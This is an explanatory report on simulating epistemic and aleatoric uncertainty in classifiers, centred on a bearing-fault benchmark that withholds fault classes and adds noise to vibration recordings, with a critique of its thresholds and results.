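# Simulating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in benchmarks with withheld classes and added noise

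## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why are they simulated?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually by giving each class a probability. Its predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that would remain even for someone who knew the true relation between input and label.

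A classifier uses readings from a vibration sensor on an electric motor and has learned to tell a healthy motor from one with a worn bearing. If a rotor bar cracks, the classifier faces a fault that was absent from its training data. The data therefore don't determine what it should output, and its output depends largely on chance details of training. An engineer could fix this by recording motors with cracked rotor bars and retraining the classifier, so the uncertainty is epistemic. If the bearing is instead slightly worn, the training data cover the fault well, but a passing truck could shake the floor enough to drown out the signal. A healthy motor and a worn one would then give much the same recording, and even a perfect model could only give probabilities. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more recordings of the same kind would not reduce it.

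*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey, illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to change. With a second sensor on the floor beside the motor, the classifier can tell the truck from the bearing, so doubt that looked irreducible goes away. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added. Adding the feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. They conclude that the two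 terms have a definite meaning only for a fixed setting, meaning the inputs, the possible labels, the family of models and the distribution that produces the data.

### From risk analysis to machine learning

Engineers used the distinction in risk analysis before it was used in machine learning. They write "aleatory" for "aleatoric", and they often had to quantify the risk of events that had rarely or never happened. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation* (Hora, 1996) covers risk models that rest on expert judgment, using hazardous waste as the example, and classifies uncertainties according to the goals of the risk process. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) is similarly pragmatic, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

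Some in the field doubted that the two kinds of uncertainty were worth separating. In the National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake hazard examined a committee's advice to keep them strictly apart and found the classification ambiguous. An analyst can treat earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events spread over an area, or as the product of faults whose number and position are unknown. Both models give about the same average hazard, but the second has far more epistemic uncertainty. The panel also noted that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before it is flipped, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and after it lands but is still covered, when the uncertainty is epistemic.

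The bet is a fair objection when someone has to decide now with the information they have, but a weaker one when the decision can wait. A doctor who is unsure because they know too little about a disease can read up on it or ask a colleague. In 2014, *Reliable Classification*, by Senge, Bösner and colleagues, used this argument to bring the distinction into machine learning, and tried its method on data about patients with chest pain. It also pointed out that standard Bayesian prediction averages over all the models that the data leave open, which hides the kind of uncertainty behind the prediction. For example, the predicted probability of heads is one half both when a coin is certainly fair and when every possible bias is equally likely. The paper's method avoided this averaging and scored the plausibility of each class separately. Epistemic uncertainty was the degree to which both classes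 remained plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty was the degree to which neither was plausible.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to deep learning, with sensor noise as a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Their experiments are an early version of the tests this report covers. They trained networks to estimate distances from single photographs, using a quarter, half and all of the Make3D dataset. On test images from the same dataset, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78 as the training data grew, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. They then tested the network trained on the full dataset on photographs from an unrelated collection of indoor scenes. The epistemic variance rose to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed, at 0.46. Kendall and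 Gal concluded that unfamiliar data raise epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Their classification results fit this less well. A network trained to label road scenes pixel by pixel had an average aleatoric entropy of 0.111 on road scenes and 0.264 on indoor ones. The epistemic estimate rose much further, almost ninefold, so the ordering they describe holds. But the aleatoric estimate still more than doubled on unfamiliar images, and most of the later benchmarks use classification.

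Engineers still use the distinction but find that the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. In their example, a part's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the part fails with probability 0.0027. That figure includes only aleatory uncertainty. In practice, an engineer has estimated all four numbers from limited data, so the failure probability is itself uncertain. A classifier's estimate of noise is also uncertain because the classifier learned it from a finite training set.

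### Getting many predictions for one input

Most neural classifiers end in a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are not a reliable measure of the network's uncertainty, because an output of 0.85 looks the same whether or not the training data support it. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus and returns 0.15 for one animal and 0.85 for the other. The network has no class for "neither", so it must divide all the probability between cat and dog.

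Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by collecting several predictions for the same input from models that all fit the training data reasonably well. If the predictions differ widely, the training data was not enough to determine the answer. There are three common ways to collect these predictions.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each fixed weight (a number that the network adjusts in training). The designer chooses a prior distribution, and training updates it to a posterior, which concentrates on the weights that explain the training data. Each draw of weights from the posterior gives one prediction. Computing the exact posterior for a large network is infeasible because it would require a sum over all possible weights, so practitioners approximate it.

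Monte Carlo dropout is one such approximation, and it is easy to set up. Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step. Designers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes over one input use different random parts of the network and give different outputs. Kendall and Gal dropped units with probability 0.2 and took 50 passes per image, which made prediction 50 times slower in some architectures.

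A deep ensemble is simpler to describe. It consists of several networks trained separately, from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order, whose outputs are then compared. Training takes a lot of compute, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that ensembles usually have only five to ten members, a rather coarse sample of the models that the data allow. How much the members differ also depends on choices largely unrelated to what the data leave uncertain. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, a paper on correcting ensemble predictions, list among these choices batch size, learning rate, weight decay, and whether each member gets the full training set or a random resample of it. Practitioners mostly set these without looking at the resulting disagreement. An ensemble's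 epistemic estimate therefore has no natural scale, and the same data can yield a larger or smaller estimate.

### Splitting the total

With several predictions in hand, the standard way to separate the two uncertainties uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the classes. For class probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K).

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and an even split between two classes has entropy 1. The decomposition then takes three steps:

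1. Average the members' probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Compute the entropy of each member's prediction separately, and average those entropies. This is the aleatoric estimate.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. The remainder is the mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Step 2 averages the entropies of the members' predictions because nobody knows which member is right. If we knew, only the entropy of that member's prediction would remain. The mutual information is therefore how much we would expect uncertainty about the label to fall if we learned which member was right.

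Suppose an ensemble has two members and the classes are "healthy" and "worn". For one recording, the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. For another recording, both members predict (0.5, 0.5). The average and the total are the same as before, but each member's entropy is now 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

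| Predictions of the two members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Heiss and colleagues compare the first pattern to doctors who give a patient contradictory diagnoses, and the second to doctors who all say they cannot make a diagnosis. The patient is equally uncertain in both cases, but would do different things next.

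The calculation uses only the predictions. If both members output (0.99, 0.01) for the cracked rotor, the total uncertainty would be 0.08 bits and the epistemic estimate would be zero, even though neither had been trained on a recording of that fault. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that these entropy measures are the right ones at all.

### Bayes risk and regret

The decomposition describes the model's outputs, whereas the Bayes risk and regret describe its errors and have true values that an estimate can get right or wrong. The Bayes risk is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which no amount of training data can remove. Regret is the avoidable part of a predictor's error, its expected loss minus the Bayes risk.

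If 70% of recordings exactly like the truck's come from worn bearings, and the loss is the chance of a wrong answer, the best possible predictor predicts "worn" and has a loss of 0.3. This is the Bayes risk for the recording. A classifier that predicts "healthy" has a loss of 0.7, so its regret is 0.4.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely this matches the entropy decomposition. For Bayesian prediction under log loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, the mutual information equals the regret that the model should expect, given its own posterior. In the two-member example, suppose one member is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The averaged prediction of (0.5, 0.5) then has an expected loss of 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits for a predictor that knew which member was right.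 The difference is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information from the table. The equality holds only for expected regret. Actual regret depends on the true probabilities, so the estimate will be poor if the model's posterior is a poor guide to them.

### Why experimenters simulate uncertainty

Checking an estimate against actual regret requires the true class probabilities for each input, but an ordinary dataset has only one label per input. If the truck recording is labelled "worn", the true probability of "worn" could have been 0.7 or 0.99, so nobody can calculate the Bayes risk or the regret for that recording from its label. Test accuracy doesn't help much either, because it combines avoidable and unavoidable errors. A few datasets have many human labels per input, but most fields have no such datasets, and machine-fault data usually have a single label that records which part the experimenter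 damaged.

Researchers therefore use proxy tasks that can be scored. The most common is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. They may belong to a new class, as the cracked rotor does, come from another domain, or be corrupted versions of familiar inputs. The experimenter knows which inputs are OOD because they added them, and can check whether an uncertainty score is higher for those inputs.

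The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random out-of-distribution (OOD) example above a random in-distribution one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Suppose two OOD recordings have epistemic scores of 0.5 and 0.2, and two in-distribution recordings have scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The OOD score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the ranking. This suits estimates that have no natural scale, but it also allows a perfect AUROC when the scores are far too large or too small.

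Experimenters cannot observe epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty in ordinary data, so they create conditions in which they expect one of them to be high. To simulate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, they leave a class out of the training data, such as all the cracked rotors, and show it to the model only in validation or testing. To simulate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, they add noise of a chosen strength to the signals. They then check whether the mutual information rises on the withheld class and whether the average entropy rises with the noise.

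## How is a test built by withholding a class and adding noise?

*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024) compares Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles on eighteen tests built from one set of vibration recordings. Six withhold a class, and the other twelve add noise to some of the recordings. In every test, the model should diagnose the familiar recordings and flag the rest as too uncertain to diagnose. The study calls both withheld and noisy recordings OOD.

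### The recordings

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn inside a fixed housing. Its inner ring turns with the shaft, its outer ring sits in the housing, and balls roll between the two. If a ring or ball has a pit, each contact with the pit causes a small impact that an accelerometer on the housing can detect.

The recordings come from Case Western Reserve University's Bearing Data Center, a public collection that fault-diagnosis researchers often use. The experimenters burned pits into bearings with electric sparks, refitted the bearings to a two-horsepower motor and measured its vibration at loads of 0 to 3 horsepower. The pits were 0.007 to 0.040 inches in diameter, and each was in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball.

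Jalayer and colleagues used six labels and cut the recordings into bursts of 512 consecutive readings, starting a new burst every 200 readings. The first burst covers readings 1 to 512, and the second covers 201 to 712. This yields about two and a half times as many examples as cutting a recording without overlap. But consecutive bursts share 312 readings, which is a problem if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data.

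Each label has 2,624 bursts, for a total of 15,744. The researchers used 70% of them (about 11,021) for training and split the rest 70/30 into test data (about 3,306) and validation data (about 1,417). The training bursts determine the network's weights, the validation bursts help decide how much uncertainty is too much, and the test bursts are used only for the final measurement.

### Withholding a class

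To withhold one of the six labels A to F, say F, the experimenter trains the network on A to E only and leaves bursts of F in the validation and test data. Because no training example is labelled F, the network will misclassify practically all of these bursts. Accuracy on F is therefore no help in comparing models, but they can differ in whether their uncertainty is higher on F than on the other five labels.

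The experimenter then puts F back, withholds E, and continues until each class has been withheld once. This gives six scenarios, and each needs its own training run because the training data differ.

Withholding each class in turn is useful because some unfamiliar faults are much harder to detect than others. In *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021) trained a Bayesian neural network on bearing data from the University of Ottawa and withheld the ball defects. They converted each recording into a small image of its frequencies over time. The entropy of the network's averaged prediction separated images made of random numbers from familiar recordings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the AUROC for ball defects was 0.895. An ordinary network with fixed weights classified one of the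 ball-defect recordings as a healthy bearing with high confidence.

In that experiment, one of the faults in the training data combined inner-ring, outer-ring and ball defects, so the network had already been trained on ball damage, though never in isolation. Withholding a label can therefore leave traces of the corresponding fault in the training data.

### Adding noise

For the noise scenarios, Jalayer and colleagues kept the training data clean and added noise to a random 20% of the validation bursts (about 283) and test bursts (about 661). They used four types of noise at three strengths, which makes twelve scenarios. One trained network of each kind can be used in all twelve, because only the validation and test data change.

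Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Intelligent Fault Diagnosis with Evidential VGG Neural Networks*, also trained on clean data and added noise only for testing, arguing that this is closer to practice. An engineer might train a network on clean laboratory recordings and then install it in a noisy factory. However, noise that was absent from the training data may not count as aleatoric.

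A noisy burst still belongs to one of the six known classes, and the network may classify it correctly. With slight noise on the healthy recordings, the network of Zhou, Chen and colleagues had an accuracy of 99.97% for that class, or about one mistake in 3,000 test examples, so it must have recognised nearly all of the 300 noisy ones. In the protocol of Jalayer and colleagues, such bursts would count as OOD, and a model that confidently gave the right diagnosis would be scored as having missed them.

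The strength of the noise is set by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is measured in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise).

Here P is power, the average of the squared readings. Solving for the noise power gives P_noise = P_signal / 10^(SNR/10). At an SNR of −5 dB, for example, the noise power is 10^0.5, or about 3.16, times the signal power. Root-mean-square amplitude is the square root of power, so the noise amplitude is about 1.78 times the signal amplitude.

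| SNR | Noise power ÷ signal power | Noise amplitude ÷ signal amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 3.16 | 1.78 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| 5 dB | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Even the mildest noise in the study is thus more than half as large as the vibration itself. To add Gaussian noise to a burst, one can proceed as follows:

1. Square the 512 readings and average them. Suppose the result is 0.04, which means a signal amplitude of 0.2.
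2. Divide by 10^(SNR/10). At −5 dB this gives a noise power of 0.126.
3. Take the square root, 0.36, and draw 512 random values from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation.
4. Add these values to the readings one by one.

The "signal" in step 1 includes whatever noise the sensor picked up during the original experiment, so the real ratio is a little worse than the nominal one.

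### The four types of noise

Gaussian noise follows the bell curve. Engineers use it widely because many small independent disturbances tend to add up to roughly that distribution. Zhou, Chen and colleagues used it to imitate the background noise of running equipment and interference on the signal line.

Impulse noise pushes a few readings to extreme values and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou, Chen and colleagues used salt-and-pepper noise, a version in which the affected values jump to the top or bottom of the range, as they might with a failing sensor. An SNR does not fully specify this noise, because it fixes only the average power. At 0 dB, impulses on 1% of the readings would each have to be ten times the signal's amplitude, while impulses on a quarter of the readings would have to be only twice as large as the signal's amplitude. A network could easily perform worse with one of these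 than with the other.

A Rayleigh noise value is the length of a vector whose horizontal and vertical components are drawn independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian. Rayleigh noise is a common model for the strength of a radio signal that arrives by many paths at once, and for the envelope of a narrow-band random vibration (the curve that traces its peaks).

The Weibull distribution has an adjustable shape parameter. It is the exponential distribution when the parameter is 1 and the Rayleigh distribution when it is 2. Engineers know it best as a model of part lifetimes and wind speeds. As noise, it can simulate lopsided disturbances that are mostly small and occasionally large.

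Rayleigh and Weibull values are never negative, so adding them unchanged raises the readings and gives the burst a constant offset as well as random scatter. Subtracting the mean from the noise beforehand (centring it) would prevent the offset. Jalayer and colleagues do not mention centring and give no settings for the Rayleigh, Weibull or impulse noise, so anyone repeating the study has to choose those settings.

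This choice makes a large difference. A Rayleigh distribution with scale σ has a mean of σ√(π/2) and an average square of 2σ². The square of the mean is π/4 of the average square, so about 79% of the noise power goes into the offset and 21% into scatter. At 0 dB, the offset would be 0.89 times the signal's amplitude and the scatter 0.46 times. That much scatter alone corresponds to an SNR of 6.7 dB, which is milder than the mildest level in the study. Centred noise at 0 dB would have more than twice as much scatter and no offset. For Weibull noise, the offset takes up half the power at shape parameter 1 and 88% at shape parameter 3.

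Any preprocessing that removes each burst's mean would also remove most of the offset, but the scatter would still be weaker than expected from the nominal SNR.

Zhou, Droguett and colleagues simulated offset and scatter as two separate sensor faults. For a "bias fault" they shifted the signal by about half its typical peak-to-peak range, and for "precision degradation" they added Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the full range. They also simulated a sensor whose readings drift steadily upward and one that multiplies every reading by about three. The entropy score detected the Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 0.999, the offset with 0.905, the drift with 0.862 and the scaling with 0.823. They chose the severity of each fault separately, so these figures do not show which faults are easier to detect in general. The figures are still a reason to use separate names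 for an offset and random scatter.

### Turning the score into a decision

Jalayer and colleagues use total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, as their uncertainty score. With five classes, an average of (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) has 1.85 bits, not far below the maximum of 2.32.

The test uses the same score for the withheld classes and the noise. It does not check whether mutual information responds to the withheld classes and average entropy to the noise, so it measures whether a model detects that something is wrong, but not which kind of uncertainty it has detected.

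Deciding which bursts to flag also requires a threshold. Jalayer and colleagues applied two separately. They took the quartile threshold from Han and Li (2022), *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis approach…*, and introduced the F1 threshold themselves.

The quartile threshold uses only clean validation bursts from the known classes. Let Q1 be the entropy that a quarter of them fall below and Q3 the entropy that a quarter of them exceed. The threshold is

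Q3 + 1.5 (Q3 − Q1).

Statisticians use the same rule to mark outliers in a box plot. Suppose eight clean bursts have entropies of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The median of the lower half is 0.05 and the median of the upper half is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. The model flags any burst above that, including the clean one at 0.60.

The rule's false alarm rate depends on the shape of the entropy distribution. If the entropies of clean bursts followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 0.35% of them. But Zhou, Droguett and colleagues found that most of their validation examples had an uncertainty near zero, with a long tail of higher values. For an exponential distribution, which has roughly that shape, the rule flags almost 5%.

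The F1 threshold uses validation data that include the OOD bursts. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged bursts that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD bursts that the model flags. Their combination is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. The experimenter tries many thresholds on the validation data, keeps the one with the highest F1, and uses it on the test data. Add three OOD bursts to the example above, with entropies of 0.40, 0.90 and 1.20:

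| Threshold | Clean bursts flagged | OOD bursts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The best threshold is 0.35, or any other value between 0.30 and 0.40. The quartile threshold of 0.55 does worse because it is set without regard to where the OOD bursts lie. F1 also depends on how common those bursts are. In the noise scenarios, where they make up 20% of the data, a model that flags everything has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

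In a factory, the engineer would need examples of the unknown fault to set the F1 threshold. Zhou, Droguett and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that most studies tuned their thresholds on OOD data, which people running safety-critical machines do not have in advance. They instead set the threshold by the model's error rate on familiar data. They sorted the validation examples by uncertainty and found the cutoff at which the model would be wrong on 3% of the examples below it. For the entropy score, this gave a threshold of about 1.0 bit, while a stricter error rate of 0.5% gave 0.33 bits. Like the quartile rule, this method requires no OOD examples, but it lets the engineer choose the level of risk.

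### The same stand-ins in earlier studies

Jalayer and colleagues list earlier work on uncertainty in fault diagnosis, which commonly uses unseen faults to represent epistemic uncertainty and sensor noise to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Han and Li, for instance, treated unseen machine faults as OOD data. They trained several networks as a deep ensemble, used the ensemble's uncertainty to warn of diagnoses that might be untrustworthy, and tried the method in two case studies.

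Some of these studies aim to separate the two uncertainties as well as detect unfamiliar data. *Towards trustworthy rotating machinery fault diagnosis via attention uncertainty in transformer* (2023) describes a network with probability distributions over its attention weights, which control how much each part of the input counts. The method splits a diagnosis's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and the tests cover three out-of-distribution scenarios.

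Zhou, Han and Droguett (2022), in *Towards trustworthy machine fault diagnosis*, made a similar distinction and defined both kinds of uncertainty by the input. Epistemic uncertainty reflects how far a test input departs from the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty refers to noise that comes from the input. A withheld fault is then a natural example of epistemic uncertainty, and a noisy recording is a natural example of aleatoric uncertainty. But if the training data are clean, a very noisy recording also departs from them, so it fits both definitions.

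By contrast, Zhou, Chen and colleagues wrote that "data uncertainty", their other name for aleatoric uncertainty, occurs when training and test data do not match because of noise or a new class. Under that definition, a withheld class produces aleatoric uncertainty. They added noise to one class of the Case Western Reserve University recordings at a time, at 4, 0 and −4 dB, and their network's average uncertainty rose from about 4% on clean data to 35%, 52% and 66%. They took the high values as a sign that the noisy recordings were OOD. Their network gives a single figure for uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which kind had risen.

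## What did the bearing-fault comparison find, and what weakens its numbers?

Jalayer and colleagues compared four models. The dropout network has two convolutional layers (short filters that slide along the signal) followed by a recurrent layer, which processes their output in order. It makes ten passes over each burst. The Bayesian network has probability distributions over the weights of its later layers and also makes ten predictions. The other two models, De1 and De2, are deep ensembles of four networks each. All four networks in De1 share one small design. De2 has two networks of that design and two larger ones that resemble the dropout network.

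### Withheld classes

The table gives averages over the six scenarios. "Unseen" is the share of bursts from the withheld class that the model flagged, and "familiar" is the share of bursts from the other five classes that it flagged by mistake.

| Model | Quartile threshold: unseen | Quartile threshold: familiar | F1 threshold: unseen | F1 threshold: familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout network | 71.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 7.0% |
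| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 8.3% |
| De1 | 93.9% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| De2 | 97.5% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 1.8% |

Each test set has about 551 unseen bursts and 2,755 familiar ones. With the quartile threshold, De2 therefore catches about 537 unseen bursts and raises about 284 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are false. With the F1 threshold, it catches about 491 unseen bursts and raises about 50 false alarms.

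With the quartile threshold, the false-alarm rates are two to three times the roughly 5% expected for an exponential distribution, so the entropies must be even more skewed, with most of them extremely close to zero. In three of the six scenarios, De1's quartile threshold was only 0.0001, which a burst exceeds as soon as its highest class probability drops below about 0.99999.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. These are the shares of unseen bursts that each model flagged with the quartile threshold:

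| Withheld class | Dropout network | Bayesian network | De1 | De2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner ring | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer ring, centered | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer ring, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer ring, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

The Bayesian network flagged more of the inner-ring bursts than any other model, but missed more than half of the healthy and ball bursts. It would have ranked first if the study had withheld only the inner-ring class. De2's lead over De1 also depends on a single class. Without the orthogonal outer-ring scenario, De1 averages 97.2% and De2 97.0%. With the F1 threshold, however, De2 stays about five points ahead even without that scenario.

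### Added noise

With Gaussian noise and the quartile threshold, the models flagged these shares of the noisy bursts:

| Noise | Dropout network | Bayesian network | De1 | De2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (−5 dB) | 74.5% | 73.9% | 78.9% | 90.1% |
| Medium (0 dB) | 48.5% | 47.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% |
| Slight (5 dB) | 18.5% | 32.5% | 66.1% | 52.1% |
| Clean bursts flagged by mistake | 10.1% | 10.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% |

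De1 does best with slight noise, but it also flags almost twice as many clean bursts as the others. The dropout network flags 18.5% of the slightly noisy bursts and 10.1% of the clean ones, so it hardly separates them. Using the F1 threshold doesn't help, because the network then flags 37.8% of the noisy bursts and 26.0% of the clean ones. That gives an F1 of about 0.31, which is lower than the 0.33 it would get by flagging every burst.

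The other types of noise follow the same pattern: all four models flag more bursts as the noise gets stronger. These results contradict Jalayer and colleagues' own conclusion that a lower SNR brings the entropies of clean and noisy bursts closer together. De2 flagged every burst with strong Weibull or Rayleigh noise, compared with 87.4% of those with strong impulse noise. If the researchers did not centre the Weibull and Rayleigh noise, its constant offset may have made those bursts easier to flag.

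One result for the Bayesian network suggests how much chance affects the figures. With slight Rayleigh noise, its F1 threshold was a little higher than its quartile threshold, but the F1 threshold flagged a larger share of the noisy bursts, 32.2% compared with 27.4%. A higher threshold cannot flag more bursts if the scores stay the same, so the network probably made fresh random predictions for each threshold. If so, a gap of five points may mean little. The study gives one figure per scenario and no spread over repeated training runs.

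### The study's conclusions and stated limits

Jalayer and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles, particularly De2, are the best choice for both kinds of uncertainty. They recommend the quartile threshold for critical machines, where a missed fault is expensive, and the F1 threshold where false alarms would waste too much of the experts' time. They advise engineers to deal with noise while collecting data.

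The researchers also argue that ensembles are faster. De2 processed the whole test set in 5.5 seconds, compared with 13.7 for the dropout network and 15.3 for the Bayesian network, although it took more than twice as long to train. The difference comes from the number of predictions per burst. De2 makes four and the dropout network makes ten, and each round of predictions takes about 1.4 seconds for both. The researchers used the smallest number that gave stable results for each model, so the saving holds if four networks are enough.

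The researchers acknowledge that they used only one dataset, and plan to repeat the comparison on recordings from Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. They also assumed that the type of noise was known and that only one type occurred at a time. A real factory may have several types at once, with no record of which ones.

The models also differ in more than how they estimate uncertainty. The first filters of the dropout and Bayesian networks cover 64 readings each, those of De1 cover three, and De2 has two networks of each kind. *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) uses wide first filters because they suppress high-frequency noise. Noise may therefore disturb De1 more than the dropout network because De1's filters are narrow. An ensemble of four copies of the dropout network, with dropout turned off, would have been a cleaner comparison.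 The results show that De2 as built flagged more than the dropout network as built, but not that training several networks was the reason.

### One score for both uncertainties

Every figure above rests on total uncertainty, which can be equally high whether De2's four networks contradict one another or are all undecided.

In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) renamed the entropy of an averaged prediction from "aleatoric" to "predictive entropy", because it also contains the disagreement between models. They measured disagreement separately by counting how many of their three classifiers voted against the ensemble's diagnosis. They tested on recordings from a machine running at a speed absent from the training data.

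Among the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy, the ensemble was wrong on 63.7% of those where at least one classifier disagreed and 28.2% of those where all three agreed. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors even when entropy is low. But it added little as a predictor beyond entropy and the two highest class probabilities. With those controlled for, the correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.017.

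Jalayer and colleagues could have calculated mutual information and average entropy from the predictions they already had. Since they report only their total, the results support De2 as a general warning of uncertainty. The results don't show that an engineer could use De2, or any of the other three, to decide whether to collect examples of a new fault or fix a noisy sensor.

### A threshold tuned on the unknown

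The F1 threshold depends on validation bursts with the same withheld class, or the same type and strength of noise, as the test bursts.

This matters most in the noise scenarios, where one trained network is tested under all twelve conditions. De1's F1 threshold was 0.0004 for slight impulse noise and 0.5559 for medium Rayleigh noise, more than a thousand times higher. Its quartile threshold was 0.0002 throughout. An engineer who installs De1 has to choose one threshold before knowing which noise will occur. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) makes the same objection to image benchmarks, where researchers often set a new threshold for each OOD dataset.

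The choice of tuning data can even change which method looks best. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of several leading detectors changed with the OOD image set used to tune them. Those detectors have more settings to tune than a single cutoff, so the effect on the bearing study may be smaller.

Their remedy is to withhold some of the known classes, train a network on the rest and tune the detector on the withheld ones. They repeat this with different random choices of classes and keep the settings that work best on average. They then use the tuned detector with a network trained on all the known classes. For the bearing data, this could mean finding a threshold with the inner-ring class withheld and testing it on ball faults, which should be absent from both training and tuning. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023),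 a widely used benchmark for images, has a similar rule that methods trained on OOD examples must not be tested on the same OOD classes. An earlier version broke this rule, and its developers write that the overlap turned detection into a "trivial supervised classification problem".

The low false-alarm rates with the F1 threshold, such as 1.8% for De2, are therefore what an engineer could achieve if they already had examples of the unknown fault. The advice to use this threshold on less critical machines is hard to follow without those examples. De2's lead over the dropout network does not depend on them. With the quartile threshold, De2 flagged 97.5% of unseen bursts and the dropout network flagged 71.4%, at a similar false-alarm rate.

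### Noisy bursts that the model gets right

In the noise scenarios, the study counts every noisy burst as one that the model should flag, even if the model diagnoses it correctly. If a model diagnoses 85 of 100 slightly noisy bursts correctly and flags only the 15 it gets wrong, it does exactly what an engineer would want, but its detection rate is 15%, compared with 50% for a model that flags half the bursts at random.

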